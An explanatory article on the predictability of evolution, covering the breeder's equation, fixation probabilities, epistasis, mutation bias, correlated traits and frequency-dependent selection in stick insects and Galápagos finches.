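# Can evolutionary outcomes be predicted from selection pressures, and what does evolution tell us about technological futures?

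## What is a selection pressure, and what would it mean to predict its outcome?

Evolution is change in the inherited characteristics of a population over generations. Natural selection, which Charles Darwin set out in *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, is the part of evolution that fits organisms to their surroundings. It requires that individuals differ, that offspring inherit some of these differences, and that some of the inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Under these conditions, the variants that leave more descendants tend to become more common. Biologists have mostly used the theory to explain the past. Whether they can also use it to predict what will evolve next matters to medicine, farming and conservation, and to writers who reason from evolution to the future of technology.

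A selection pressure is a feature of the environment, such as an antibiotic, that makes some heritable variants leave more descendants than others. Wortel, Agashe and colleagues (2022) write in *Towards evolutionary predictions* that if people treat bacteria with an antibiotic, and the bacteria have or acquire heritable differences in susceptibility, the population will become resistant. A variant's fitness is its expected number of descendants in a given environment, relative to its rivals. The definition includes the environment because a mutation that protects a bacterium from the drug typically lowers its fitness where there is no drug.

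An organism's genotype is its set of inherited instructions, and its phenotype is its body and behaviour. Selection acts on phenotypes, but parents pass on genotypes. Suppose that a drought kills the small-beaked birds in a population, and that beak size depends entirely on how well the birds' parents fed them. The survivors have larger beaks than the dead, so selection has taken place, but their chicks will have beaks like those of earlier generations. Biologists therefore distinguish the selection pressure from the response to selection, which is the change in a population's inherited traits that the pressure causes. Svensson (2023) treats the two as distinct processes and quotes the geneticist Ronald Fisher, who wrote in 1930 that "Natural selection is not evolution."

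Burford Reiskind, Moody and colleagues (2021), in *Nothing in Evolution Makes Sense Except in the Light of Biology*, argue that even if biologists can predict future selection, they may not be able to predict which genotypes and phenotypes will respond to it. For example, we can be fairly sure that a warming climate will make heat a stronger selection pressure on many lizards, but still not know whether a particular population will evolve a different physiology, start foraging at dawn, or die out.

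### From environment to outcome

It helps to break the path from cause to result into a chain with four links:

1. The environment creates a selection pressure.
2. The pressure acts on whatever heritable variation the population contains.
3. The population responds.
4. Responses accumulate, over many generations, into long-run outcomes such as a new organ, a new species or an extinction.

A prediction of the final outcome needs all four, and it can fail at any of them.

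To know the pressure in advance, a forecaster has to know the future environment, including the weather, pollution, and the numbers of predators, parasites and competitors, which are themselves evolving. *Nothing in evolution makes sense (is predictable) except in the light of biology*, an earlier manuscript of the 2021 article, notes that predictions from known pressures work well only while the environment can be trusted to stay constant.

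The genetic variation that selection acts on may be missing. *Wolbachia versus dengue*, a set of forecasts about mosquitoes that carry the bacterium *Wolbachia* and the dengue virus they might transmit, warns that even where a trait has clear benefits, "evolutionary progress remains hostage to genetic variation." It is also hard to measure how much variation there is. *Prediction in ecology and evolution* (Hendry 2023) describes a team that reported in 2009 that several species of fruit fly had no heritable variation in their resistance to drying out, which would have implied that they could not adapt to a drier climate. In 2014 two members of that team reported a reasonable amount of variation in the same species when tested under more realistic increases in dryness.

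Hendry describes adaptation by natural selection as in essence a syllogism, in which pressure and variation together lead to a response. This holds if all else is equal. In a small population, chance changes in the frequency of variants (genetic drift) can swamp the effect of selection, and many field studies have found selection on heritable traits without the expected response. For example, biologists had expected heavy fishing to change Atlantic cod genetically, but according to Wortel and colleagues it does not seem to have done so. Populations can also respond in unexpected ways. Cockroaches that encounter insecticide in sweetened bait might evolve resistance to the poison, but some evolved an aversion to glucose instead. A researcher who had looked only at genes for resistance would have missed this adaptation, even after predicting the pressure correctly.

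As responses to selection accumulate over long periods, the outcome also depends on events that no study of a living population would reveal, such as an asteroid strike or the appearance of a wholly new kind of trait. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould was considering this scale when he argued in 1989 that a rerun of life's history would be unlikely to end in anything like humans.

### The breeder's equation

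For a single generation, the step from pressure to response has a formula. Animal and plant breeders rely on it, hence its name:

**R = h²S**

*S*, the selection differential, measures how strongly selection has acted on a trait. It is the trait's average among the individuals that go on to breed minus its average in the whole population before selection. *R*, the response, is the average among the offspring minus that same original average. *h²*, the narrow-sense heritability, is the share of the trait's variation that comes from gene effects that simply add together and that parents pass on to their offspring. It runs from 0 to 1. The square is part of the symbol, so no squaring is needed.

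In an imaginary population of birds, beaks are 10 mm deep on average. A drought kills many of the birds, and those that survive to breed have beaks averaging 12 mm, so *S* is 2 mm. If the heritability is 0.5, then *R* = 0.5 × 2 mm = 1 mm, and the next generation should average 11 mm. The other millimetre is lost because it came from causes that chicks do not inherit, such as their parents' good feeding.

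If we plot the average beak depth of each pair's offspring against the average of the two parents, the slope of the line is the heritability, *h²*. The offspring of selected parents should therefore average the old mean plus *h²* times the difference between the selected parents' mean and the old mean. Subtracting the old mean from both sides gives the breeder's equation, as LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* shows. If the line is flat, there is no response, however strong the selection (Walsh 2016, lecture notes).

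Macmillan's *Predicting the Response to Selection* gives a real example of artificial selection, in which people choose which individuals reproduce. The geneticist G. A. Clayton and his colleagues worked with fruit flies that averaged 35.3 abdominal bristles, and estimated the heritability of bristle number at 0.52. They bred from flies that averaged 40.6 bristles, a selection differential of 5.3. Multiplying that by the heritability gives an expected response of about 2.8 bristles, or an average of about 38.1 in the next generation.

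Clayton's group chose its own selection differential, *S*. In the wild, biologists measure *S* after an event such as a drought has killed part of the population. The equation predicts the response to a given *S*, but it can't be used to predict *S* from the environment. This is one reason it has worked so well in maize breeding, where the breeder chooses *S*.

The equation also becomes less accurate over many generations. Walsh and Lynch's chapter *Short term changes in the mean* presents it as a good approximation for one generation of selection, starting from a population that selection has not yet altered. If we applied it a hundred times to the imaginary birds with the same heritability and selection differential, it would predict beaks 110 mm deep, but both values would change long before then. Heritability is specific to a population, environment and time, and selection alters it.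 Once every bird carries a favoured variant, that variant no longer contributes to the differences between birds. The selection differential also shrinks as beaks approach the best size for the available seeds.

Selection on one trait can also change others. Geneticists write the change in several traits over one generation as Δz̄ = **G**β, where Δz̄ lists the change in the average of each trait, β gives the direction and strength of selection on each, and **G** is a table of how much heritable variation each trait has and how much the traits vary together. If the genes that deepen beaks also lengthen legs, a drought that selects only on beaks will change legs too. But **G** also evolves, and Burford Reiskind and colleagues note that there is no simple equation for predicting how.

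*The Paradox of Predictability Provides a Bridge Between Micro- and Macroevolution* (Tsuboi, Sztepanacz and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence that variation measured today predicts evolution over millions of years better than this reasoning implies. One study compared 20 features of wing shape in 110 species of fruit flies and their relatives, which had been diverging for at least 30 million years. The features that had evolved fastest across the group were those with the most genetic variation within a single living species. Of 36 studies in a recent review, 30 found a positive correlation of this kind.

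Drift alone, acting on the available variation, should have changed the flies' wings about 10,000 times faster than they did change. A shortage of variation therefore does not explain what held evolution back, which is why Tsuboi and colleagues call the result a paradox. The prediction is also limited, because knowing which features tend to diverge most is not enough to predict the shape of a given species' wing.

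### Forecasts and repeatability

Biologists use "prediction" in several senses, and success in one can be mistaken for success in another. Hendry distinguishes five. Prophecy is prediction about the future, diagnosis is about the present, and history is about the past, provided the predictor does not yet know the answer. Repeatability is the tendency of similar conditions to produce similar results. Fate is an outcome that seems almost inevitable, such as an arms race between predators and prey driven by a feedback loop.

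Some of the best-known predictions in evolutionary biology concern things that had already evolved. In 1862 Darwin inferred that Madagascar must have moths with a proboscis 10 to 11 inches long. The biologist Richard Alexander reasoned that evolution should, under the right conditions, produce a vertebrate that lives in colonies like those of ants, before anyone knew that the naked mole rat does. These bold inferences support the theory, but they were not forecasts in the sense of statements about a future state made before anyone observes it.

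Another concept, repeatability, is the degree to which separate populations evolve the same result under the same conditions. It can support a forecast. For example, if five populations of fish have evolved the same colour in streams without predators, a sixth in such a stream probably will too. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* contrasts this with prediction in physics, which usually uses a model to calculate a final state from starting conditions. A biologist who relies on repeatability doesn't need a model or an understanding of why the result recurs, but she must already know something about the final state, usually the environment the population will be in.

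Repeatability and predictability can each exist without the other. In a chaotic system, two populations that started in exactly the same state and met no random events would follow the same course, but a tiny error in measuring that starting state would ruin a forecast. Conversely, researchers forecast which influenza strains will be common next season, even though there is only one worldwide epidemic and no second copy to compare it with. They do this partly by looking for the branches of the virus's family tree that have recently split the most. Wortel and colleagues say these forecasts are useful up to about a year ahead and that their success is still limited.

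### Level of description and time span

A forecast must also specify what it predicts. Wortel and colleagues list genotypes, phenotypes, fitness and population size among the things one could predict. They compare the choice to weather forecasting, where one person needs to know whether it will rain and another, worried about floods, needs to know how much. The level of description is how much detail the forecast gives about the outcome. For bacteria exposed to an antibiotic, one could predict a function (they will survive the drug), a trait (they will pump it out of the cell), or an exact mutation.

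A less specific prediction is often safer, because there are usually several ways for it to come true. The bacterium *Pseudomonas* readily evolves wrinkled colonies that compete for access to oxygen, commonly by one of three genetic routes. When researchers blocked all three, they found 13 others that produced the same wrinkled form. A forecast of wrinkled colonies would still have been correct, even though a forecast of the usual mutations would have failed. *Reflections on the Predictability of Evolution* makes the general point that knowing which features are fittest does not necessarily let us predict which gene will change.

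This tendency has exceptions. In 19 of 20 HIV patients treated with a single drug, 3TC, the same resistance mutation took over the virus population within three months. Wortel and colleagues call the case exceptional, but it shows that evolution can be predictable at the level of genes. And traits can be hard to predict. Among mosquitofish in the Bahamas' blue holes, which are flooded caves, the presence or absence of predators explained less than half of the variation in the fishes' traits.

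Coarse forecasts also have drawbacks, since one like "the population will adapt somehow" is hard to prove wrong and of little use to a doctor choosing a drug. Burford Reiskind and colleagues arrange the possible predictions in ascending levels: that evolution will occur at all, that average fitness will rise, which traits will change, in which direction, by how much, through which genes, and, at the top, how several interacting species will evolve together. They think the direction of change should generally be predictable and that predicting its amount is an achievable goal, but that the exact genetic details may never be predictable over long periods in natural environments.

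How quickly a forecast becomes unreliable depends on the level of biological organization it covers. For molecules and populations, Burford Reiskind and colleagues expect "predictive decay", with some success over a few generations and very little over hundreds or millions. They hypothesize that whole ecosystems may remain highly predictable over long periods, given reasonable knowledge of the future climate. For example, we can be confident that trees will form the canopy of a future forest, even though we can't predict which species.

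Whether better science could slow the decay depends on its cause. The American Genetic Association, reporting 2020 work by Nosil and colleagues, separates data limits, which come from ignorance about environments, genes and past conditions, from random limits, which come from chance. More measurement can sometimes reduce data limits but not random ones. Chance matters less in some populations than in others. The virus population inside one HIV patient is so large, and mutates so fast, that every feasible mutation will appear within a short time, so it hardly matters which comes first. In a small population, a useful mutation may take a long time to appear, and more data would not help us predict when.

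## Why can the same selection pressure produce different outcomes?

Even after a useful mutation appears, it will probably vanish. A new mutation starts out in a single individual, which may die young or fail to reproduce for reasons that have nothing to do with the mutation. If carriers of a mutation leave 1% more descendants on average than their rivals, the mutation has about a 2% chance of eventually spreading to every member of a large population, and will otherwise die out.

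In general, a new mutation with a small advantage *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of taking over a large population. Fisher began to work this out in 1922. He realised, as *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio* explains, that biologists can study the carriers of a very rare mutation in isolation from the rest of the population. Let *P* be the probability that the mutation survives. It dies out if every offspring of the first carrier founds a line that dies out. If the number of offspring varies at random around an average of 1 + *s* (following what statisticians call a Poisson distribution), then:

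**1 − P = e^(−(1 + s)P)**

When *s* is 0.01, the solution is *P* = 0.0197, which is very close to 2*s*.

Much of the risk of loss comes in the first generation. *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context* puts the chance that a slightly favourable mutation disappears then at about 37%. The overall risk is greater in species where a few individuals produce most of the young. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives the survival probability as 2*s* divided by the variance in the number of offspring, so if that variance were 10 instead of 1, our mutation would survive only 0.2% of the time.

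Selection still greatly improves a mutation's chance of spreading. A mutation with no effect on fitness has a one-in-a-million chance of taking over a population of a million, because each of the million copies of the gene is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later ones. A mutation with a 1% advantage has a one-in-50 chance. If it keeps arising, it will eventually take over, and in a large population it may soon arise 50 times. In a small population, some other useful mutation may take over first. Two populations under the same pressure can therefore acquire different mutations, or the same mutations in a different order. Whether this leads to different outcomes depends on how the mutations interact.

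### Two mutations that don't work together

Epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are already present. Biologists picture its consequences using the fitness landscape, a map from each possible genotype to its fitness that the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. A genotype is a peak if every genotype one mutation away has lower fitness.

The smallest useful example has two sites in the genome. The first can carry *a* or the mutation *A*, and the second can carry *b* or the mutation *B*.

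| Genotype | Fitness | Single changes that raise fitness |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 1.00 | gaining A, gaining B |
| Ab | 1.03 | none |
| aB | 1.02 | none |
| AB | 0.99 | losing A, losing B |

Each mutation is useful by itself, but together they are harmful. If their effects simply added up, AB would have a fitness of 1.05, and every population would end there whichever mutation it acquired first. *In the Light of Evolution* (2009) likewise explains that engineers could always improve a protein by adding one beneficial mutation after another if there were no epistasis, but that because of epistasis they may have to accept neutral or harmful changes before they can improve it further.

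In our landscape, Ab and aB are both peaks. Suppose a large population starts at ab, and mutations are so rare that each one takes over or dies out before the next appears. *Mutation bias and the predictability of evolution* (Cano, Gitschlag and colleagues, 2023) gives the rate of evolution under these conditions as the rate at which a mutation arises multiplied by its chance of taking over. By the 2*s* rule, that chance is 6% for A and 4% for B. If A and B arise equally often, the probability that A takes over first is therefore 6/(6 + 4), or 60%. Out of 100 identical populations, we expect about 60 to reach Ab and 40 to reach aB, even though Ab is the fittest genotype in all of them.

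If B instead arises three times as often as A, the rates are in the ratio of 6 to 12, and the population reaches aB about 67% of the time. The less fit genotype is now the more likely outcome, although the selection pressure is the same.

A population at aB can't easily move to the higher peak, because whether it loses B first or gains A first, it passes through a genotype with lower fitness. Drift may carry a small population through that genotype. Piszkin and Vural (2025), in *Evolutionary Hysteresis*, studied a similar two-site model and found that the rate of escape falls exponentially as the population grows, since chance fluctuations matter less. Very large populations may also escape by producing individuals in which both changes happen at once.

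Piszkin and Vural also looked for this kind of dependence on history in bacteria from a Wisconsin lake, using two decades of genetic samples. For about 65% of the variants that rose and fell with the seasons, frequency at a given water temperature depended on how the temperature had changed beforehand. Epistasis could explain this, but their simulations produced the same pattern without it when conditions changed faster than the population could respond.

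### Five mutations in 120 orders

Biologists have measured some real fitness landscapes. In *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins* (2006), Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues studied an enzyme that bacteria use to break down penicillin and related antibiotics. Five mutations in its gene together make *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium, about 100,000 times more resistant to the antibiotic cefotaxime. The five mutations could in principle arise in 120 different orders (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1).

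Weinreich's team built all 32 combinations of the five mutations, put each into bacteria, and measured how much cefotaxime the bacteria could withstand. They counted an order of mutations as one selection could follow only if every step increased resistance. Of the 120 possible orders, 18 met this condition.

Four of the five mutations failed to help in at least some combinations. For example, M182T had no clear effect on its own, but in bacteria that already had G238S, it raised the dose of cefotaxime they could tolerate from 1.4 to 32 micrograms per millilitre. The likely reason is that G238S makes the enzyme better at destroying cefotaxime but also less stable and more likely to clump. M182T offsets these drawbacks by stabilising the enzyme and reducing clumping, though it slightly reduces its activity.

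The 18 open orders were not equally likely. Weinreich and colleagues calculated that if every beneficial mutation had the same chance of taking over, half of all runs would follow four of the orders. If mutations with larger benefits had a better chance, which is more realistic, half would follow just two.

However, none of these runs would get stuck. Every combination except the complete set of five could be improved by at least one further mutation, so the landscape has a single peak and selection should always lead there. Epistasis here restricts the route but not the endpoint, whereas in the two-site landscape it creates two possible endpoints.

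De Visser, Elena and colleagues (2018) explain in *The utility of fitness landscapes and big data for predicting evolution* how epistasis affects what can be predicted. When epistasis is weak, one may be able to predict the outcome but not the path. When it is strong, the landscape is rugged, with many peaks, and it is hard to tell which one a population will climb because that can depend on where it starts. Once the population is climbing a particular peak, few paths may remain, and the rest of its course becomes easier to predict.

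*Replaying the Tape of Life* (Lobkovsky and Koonin, 2012) describes an analysis of six mutations in a malaria parasite gene involved in drug resistance. Three combinations gave high resistance, but evolution should reach one of them much more often than the others, presumably because more uphill paths lead to it. The paper also reports an experiment that put 12 copies of an *E. coli* resistance gene through repeated rounds of mutation and selection with the antibiotic cefotaxime. The useful mutations tended to appear in the same order, and the first to become established had a particularly strong influence on what followed.

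De Visser and colleagues think that experiment partly confirms Weinreich's predictions. They contrast it with work on a tobacco virus, in which researchers started populations at various distances from a known peak. The populations moved through other parts of the landscape instead of following the expected path.

One reason for such failures is that the maps are tiny. The complete landscapes available to Lobkovsky and Koonin in 2012 covered at most eight sites, each with two versions. Biologists also chose most of these mutations because they were already known to be important, which probably makes the mapped region look more rugged than its surroundings. Mutations outside the map may offer a way around an obstacle. *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, a later study of a protein with four variable sites, again found that a few paths accounted for most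 of the runs. It also found that routes longer than the shortest one help populations to adapt.

### How similar are the paths?

The number of open paths is a poor measure of predictability. Roy (2009), in *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, reanalysed Weinreich's data to calculate how likely two separate runs are to acquire the mutations in exactly the same order. This probability is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the orders. If all 120 orders were equally likely, it would be 1/120, or about 0.8%. Roy found 7.8% if all beneficial mutations have the same chance of taking over, and 20.9% if those with larger benefits have a better chance.

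Weinreich's team had assumed that only steps that increase resistance can take over. When Roy also allowed steps with no effect, the number of open orders rose from 18 to 78. But if a neutral step is 1% as likely to occur as a beneficial one, the chance that two runs follow the same order falls only from 7.8% to 7.4%, because most of the extra orders are almost never used. If neutral steps are as likely as beneficial ones, which happens when selection is weak compared with drift, the chance falls to 1.9%.

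Even this measure treats two nearly identical paths the same as two very different ones. *Predictability of Evolutionary Trajectories in Fitness Landscapes* (Lobkovsky, Wolf and Koonin, 2011) instead measures how far apart the paths are, using the average number of mutations that separate each genotype on one path from the nearest genotype on the other. A forecaster can still roughly predict the intermediate stages if many paths are open but all run close together, but not if only a few are open and they are scattered across the landscape.

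On a perfectly smooth landscape, each mutation has the same effect in every combination, so mutations can occur in any order and the path is as unpredictable as it can be. Lobkovsky and colleagues found that paths diverge less on rougher landscapes. They compared two measured landscapes, including Weinreich's, with versions in which they had randomly shuffled the fitness values among the genotypes. The real landscapes were much smoother than the shuffled ones and resembled landscapes in which the effects of mutations add up, with a moderate amount of noise.

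From results like these, Lobkovsky and Koonin conclude that short-term evolution in a fixed environment is strongly constrained. They add that replaying evolution might produce life considerably more like existing life than Gould expected. The first claim has much better evidence than the second, because the measured landscapes cover a handful of sites in single proteins, while Gould was writing about hundreds of millions of years.

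### Which mutations arise most often?

In the two-site example, the outcome changed when B began to arise more often than A. Such biases are common in real organisms. In a wide range of species, mutations that swap one of DNA's four chemical letters for a chemically similar one are more common than other changes. These biases can affect the outcome when adaptation has to wait for a new mutation. Biologists long assumed that they could hardly affect adaptation, because selection is so much stronger than mutation, but that assumption is reasonable only when all the relevant variants are already present in the population.

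Cano and colleagues describe two experiments that tested the effect directly. In one, researchers exposed 192 populations of *E. coli* to rising doses of the antibiotic cefotaxime. Some populations came from strains with defects in DNA repair or copying that made particular types of mutation more frequent. These strains tended to become resistant through those types of mutation.

The other experiment compared two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that had lost the ability to swim. One adapted through the same mutation more than 95% of the time, while the other adapted through mutations in several genes. The researchers suspected that the favoured mutation lay at a hotspot, a stretch of DNA where mutations are unusually common. They removed the hotspot from the first strain and created it in the second, using only changes that left the resulting protein the same. The first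 strain then adapted through mutations in several genes, while the second usually adapted through the hotspot mutation.

Ordinary differences in mutation rate can also outweigh differences in fitness. Researchers grew 284 cultures of another *Pseudomonas* species with the antibiotic rifampicin and found 35 different resistance mutations in one gene. Among the 11 with measured mutation rates, the most frequent arose about 30 times as often as the rarest. All 35 mutations were so beneficial that their chances of taking over differed only about twofold, from 45% to 83%. (The 2*s* rule applies only to small advantages, and no mutation's chance can exceed 100%.) The two most common outcomes had only middling fitness, so predictions based on fitness alone would have been wrong, even with perfect measurements.

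The influence of these biases fades when mutations are plentiful. In simulations by Cano and colleagues, the influence was at full strength when population size times mutation rate was about 0.0001, and most of the decline came as that product rose from 0.01 to 1. The two-site example shows why. In a huge population, A and B would both become established at about the same time, and their carriers would compete. Even if aB began three times as common as Ab, Ab would overtake it after a little over 110 generations because its fitness is 1% higher.

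Forecasters can use a mutation bias if they know about it. *Mutation bias interacts with composition bias to influence adaptive evolution* used simulations to measure how widely populations spread across the possible paths to the highest fitness peak, and found that mutation bias was considerably more likely to make evolution more predictable than less predictable. Some of what looks like chance if you study only selection is therefore a regularity in how variation arises.

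### Common solutions and rare ones

Another bias would exist even if every DNA letter mutated at the same rate. Many genotypes can produce the same phenotype, and some phenotypes have far more genotypes than others. Schaper and Louis (2014), in *The arrival of the frequent*, studied this with RNA, a molecule similar to DNA whose strands fold on themselves. The sequence of letters is the genotype and the folded shape is the phenotype. One shape in their model could be produced by 460,557,583 different sequences.

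This makes shape easier to forecast than sequence, for the same reason that the wrinkled bacterial colonies described earlier were easier to forecast than their genes. It also allows populations to diverge in sequence without any visible difference between them. Because a single mutation can turn each sequence into a different set of new ones, two populations with the same shape and fitness may be able to reach different new shapes. In one experiment, bacteria evolved the ability to feed on citrate only after earlier mutations that, according to Lobkovsky and Koonin, gave no advantage themselves.

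Schaper and Louis derived how long a population takes to discover a given phenotype. In a population varied enough to explore widely, the median time is:

**T = ln 2 / (NLμφ)**

Here *N* is the number of individuals, *L* the length of the genome, and *μ* the mutation rate per letter, so *NLμ* is the number of new mutations in each generation. The last term, *φ*, is the fraction of mutations from the current phenotype that lead to the new one. Suppose a population produces 10 mutations per generation. If one mutation in 100 leads to the new phenotype, that phenotype should appear within about 7 generations. If only one in 10 million does, the wait is about 690,000 generations.

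Differences this large do occur in the RNA model. Single mutations to the 460 million sequences with the starting shape could produce 8,638 other shapes. Schaper and Louis simulated a population of 100 for 2 billion generations, during which 4,933 of these shapes appeared and the other 3,705 never did.

They then let a population improve by evolving either a fairly common shape or a rarer, fitter one. No single mutation led from one to the other, so they were separate peaks. The population was much more likely to settle on the common shape, even when the rare one was much fitter, because the common shape had usually taken over before the rare one became established. Schaper and Louis call this "the arrival of the frequent". Raising the mutation rate made the rare shape more likely to appear, but it also caused its carriers to produce more defective offspring, because mutations destroyed the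 rare shape more easily.

Real RNA molecules have properties beyond the outline of their fold, and fitness in nature rarely stays constant for 2 billion generations. Schaper and Louis acknowledge both points but argue that such enormous differences in discovery time would probably persist in some form in more realistic models. If they are right, a forecaster who considers only fitness may predict a phenotype that never arises in the population.

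### Traits that change together

Traits such as beak depth and leg length usually depend on many genes, and populations often already contain plenty of variation in them. The response can still differ from what selection favours, because the same genes may affect several traits. The equation Δz̄ = **G**β, introduced above, describes this effect.

Take the imaginary birds in which the genes that deepen beaks also lengthen legs. Let the genetic variance of each trait be 1, and the covariance between them, which measures how much they vary together, be 0.8. Selection favours deeper beaks with a strength of 1 and shorter legs with a strength of 0.5, so β = (1, −0.5). The changes in one generation are:

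- **Beak depth:** (1 × 1) + (0.8 × −0.5) = 0.6
- **Leg length:** (0.8 × 1) + (1 × −0.5) = 0.3

Legs get longer even though selection favours shorter ones. Selection on legs alone would have shortened them by 0.5, but selection on beaks lengthens them by 0.8. Beaks change by 0.6 instead of 1 because selection against long legs limits their change.

If we keep the selection pressure and the variances the same, and change only the covariance, we get very different responses:

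| Covariance | Change in beak depth | Change in leg length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| −0.8 | 1.4 | −1.3 |

The row for a covariance of 0.5 shows one possible reason why biologists in some field studies find selection on a heritable trait but no response. Legs are heritable and under selection, but selection on beaks exactly cancels the effect on legs. A biologist who measured only legs could not detect this.

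Such a correlation need not be permanent. With a covariance of 0.8, a few birds still have genes for deep beaks and short legs. If there is a single best combination of beak and leg, and selection keeps favouring it, the population may eventually reach it indirectly. If there are several good combinations, the initial direction of change can determine which one the population approaches. If the covariance were 1, the two traits would always vary together, and selection could not change one without the other until new mutations separated them.

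### When is the response predictable?

The response to a known selection pressure is most predictable when the population is large and already has plenty of variation, selection is strong and steady, and the problem has either few solutions or interchangeable ones.

Large populations help make evolution predictable because drift is weaker in them and useful mutations arise repeatedly, but they don't remove every source of uncertainty. In Piszkin and Vural's model, a larger population was more likely to remain trapped on whichever fitness peak it had reached. De Visser and colleagues also cite a 2013 paper in which Szendro and colleagues found that predictability does not simply rise with population size.

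When many individuals already carry a useful variant, selection doesn't have to wait for a mutation, and the variant is much less likely to be lost by chance. If a variant has a 1% advantage, each carrier's line in a large population has about a 98% chance of dying out. With 1,000 carriers, the chance that all of their lines die out is about 0.98^1000, or roughly 2 in a billion. Breeders can predict the next generation so well partly because they start with populations in which useful variants are already common, and can measure how the traits vary together.

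Strong selection also makes new beneficial mutations more likely to survive. A mutation with a 10% advantage survives about 18% of the time, compared with 2% for a 1% advantage. Selection must also remain steady long enough for rare phenotypes to appear. If the environment changes before a rare phenotype appears, it may never evolve.

The number of ways to adapt affects how detailed a forecast can be. Lobkovsky and Koonin describe an experiment in which a device kept raising the dose of an antibiotic as *E. coli* adapted. With trimethoprim, the resistance mutations were confined to a single gene and the stretch of DNA that controls it, and they appeared in much the same order in different populations. With chloramphenicol and doxycycline, resistance involved about a dozen genes, and separate populations shared far fewer exact mutations. The researchers attributed this difference to the many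 more ways to resist these two drugs. A forecast that resistance would evolve would have been correct for all three drugs, but a forecast of the gene involved would have done well only for trimethoprim.

Having many solutions therefore makes prediction only slightly harder if they all do the same job and we are predicting only that job. If A and B in the two-site landscape both make a bacterium pump an antibiotic out of its cell, we can predict the pumping without knowing which peak the population will reach.

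## What happens to forecasts when the selection pressure itself changes?

Selection pressures in the wild seldom stay constant, and how much this harms a forecast depends largely on why they change. In two long field studies, biologists have a good idea of what causes the selection, yet a population's past predicts its future poorly in one and very well in the other.

Past beak sizes are a poor guide to later ones in the medium ground finch on Daphne Major, a small Galápagos island where the biologists Peter and Rosemary Grant have studied the species since the 1970s. Rainfall changes the island's mix of small and large seeds, and in a drought that mix can determine which beaks are most useful. Nosil, Flaxman and colleagues (2020) report in *Increasing our ability to predict contemporary evolution* that predictions from past beak sizes account for only about 14% of the variation in later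 ones (*r²* ≈ 0.14).

Nobody can foresee the droughts, and even a perfect rainfall forecast would not fully predict the seed supply. In *Laplace's demon in biology*, Gompert, Flaxman and colleagues compared the island's seed supply with the total rainfall over five years and found that rainfall explained about half of the variation in seed supply.

A good example is *Timema cristinae*, a wingless stick insect that lives on shrubs in California. Some of these insects are plain green, which hides them on the broad leaves of *Ceanothus*, and others have a white stripe down the back, which hides them on the needle-like leaves of *Adenostoma*. Birds probably hunt for whichever form they have been finding most often, so each form survives better when it is rare. This pattern is called negative frequency-dependent selection.

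In one experiment on *Adenostoma*, Gompert and colleagues report, researchers released 100 striped insects and 400 plain ones, then recaptured 52% of the striped but only about 16% of the plain. When 80% of the released insects were striped, the two forms survived about equally well. In a wild population that biologists followed for 18 years, a rise in the striped form one year usually led to a fall the next, and Nosil and colleagues put the *r²* at about 0.90.

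Someone who counts the striped insects this year already knows much of what will determine selection next year, but a finch forecaster needs information that studying the finches can't provide. How much the lack of that information limits a forecast depends on the kind of fluctuation. *Predicting population genetic change in an autocorrelated random environment* distinguishes the variance of environmental noise (how large the fluctuations are) from its autocorrelation (how closely one period resembles the next). Large fluctuations are less of a problem if next year will probably be like this year. The speed of change also matters. Wortel and colleagues cite experiments in which yeast exposed to rising salt levels evolved more predictably when the rise was gradual.

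### Ten populations of stick insects

One population can't show whether its swings are typical. In *Evolution repeats itself in replicate long-term studies in the wild*, Nosil, de Carvalho and colleagues (2024) therefore compiled 30 years of data on 48,349 insects, focusing on ten sites with at least ten years of counts each. The insects have one generation a year and move only about 12 metres per generation. Most of the sites are kilometres apart, so each population changes more or less independently.

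The team summarised each population's behaviour with a number, *D*, that the geneticist Richard Lewontin introduced in the 1950s. To find it, we plot the change in the frequency of striped insects from one year to the next against their frequency in the first year. *D* is the slope of the line near the equilibrium, the frequency at which neither form has an advantage. If the equilibrium is 70% striped and *D* is −0.5, a striped frequency of 80% should fall by about 5 percentage points, to 75%, the next year.

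*D* was negative at all ten sites, averaging −0.48 and ranging from −0.70 to −0.32. A negative slope does not establish frequency-dependent selection by itself, because a frequency that varied at random would also tend to fall after an unusually high year. The researchers therefore put insects on experimental *Adenostoma* bushes and varied the share of striped ones from 5% to 95% in steps of 5 percentage points. The more common striped insects were, the worse they survived relative to plain ones. The team used these results to calculate an equilibrium of 75% striped, close to the 70% average in wild populations on that shrub.

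However, frequency dependence of this strength should not keep a population swinging for decades. Chevin, Gompert and Nosil (2021), in *Frequency dependence and the predictability of evolution in a changing environment*, worked out what different values of *D* imply. If a population starts a small distance δ from its equilibrium, its distance after *t* generations is approximately:

**(1 + D)^t × δ**

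In a large population and a constant environment, this leads to four kinds of behaviour:

| Value of *D* | What happens after a disturbance |
|---|---|
| Between 0 and −1 | The frequency returns gradually to equilibrium |
| Between −1 and −2 | It overshoots, but the swings shrink |
| Somewhat below −2 | Regular swings continue indefinitely |
| Far below −2 | The swings can become chaotic |

With a *D* of −0.48, a population 10 points from equilibrium should be about 5 points away after one year and less than 1 point away after four. But the swings did not shrink over time at any of the ten sites, so something must keep pushing the populations away from equilibrium. Genetic drift is not strong enough, since the real yearly changes were 1.3 to 2.7 times as large as those in simulations that combined drift with frequency-dependent selection. Nosil and colleagues suspect other kinds of selection,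 or migration from nearby, but have not identified the cause.

These unexplained pushes limit how well anyone can forecast changes in the insects. If the pushes are random, Chevin and colleagues calculate that last year's change explains a share *D*²/4 of the variation in this year's change, which is about 6% when *D* is −0.48 and 12% when it is −0.70. In the same model, the current frequency is a better guide because it explains a share −*D*/2 of the variation in the next change, or 24% when *D* is −0.48. These shares are all far below 0.90, which came from a single population and a different kind of analysis, so we shouldn't expect such accurate forecasts at every site. The evidence that populations tend to move back towards equilibrium is much stronger, since all ten did so.

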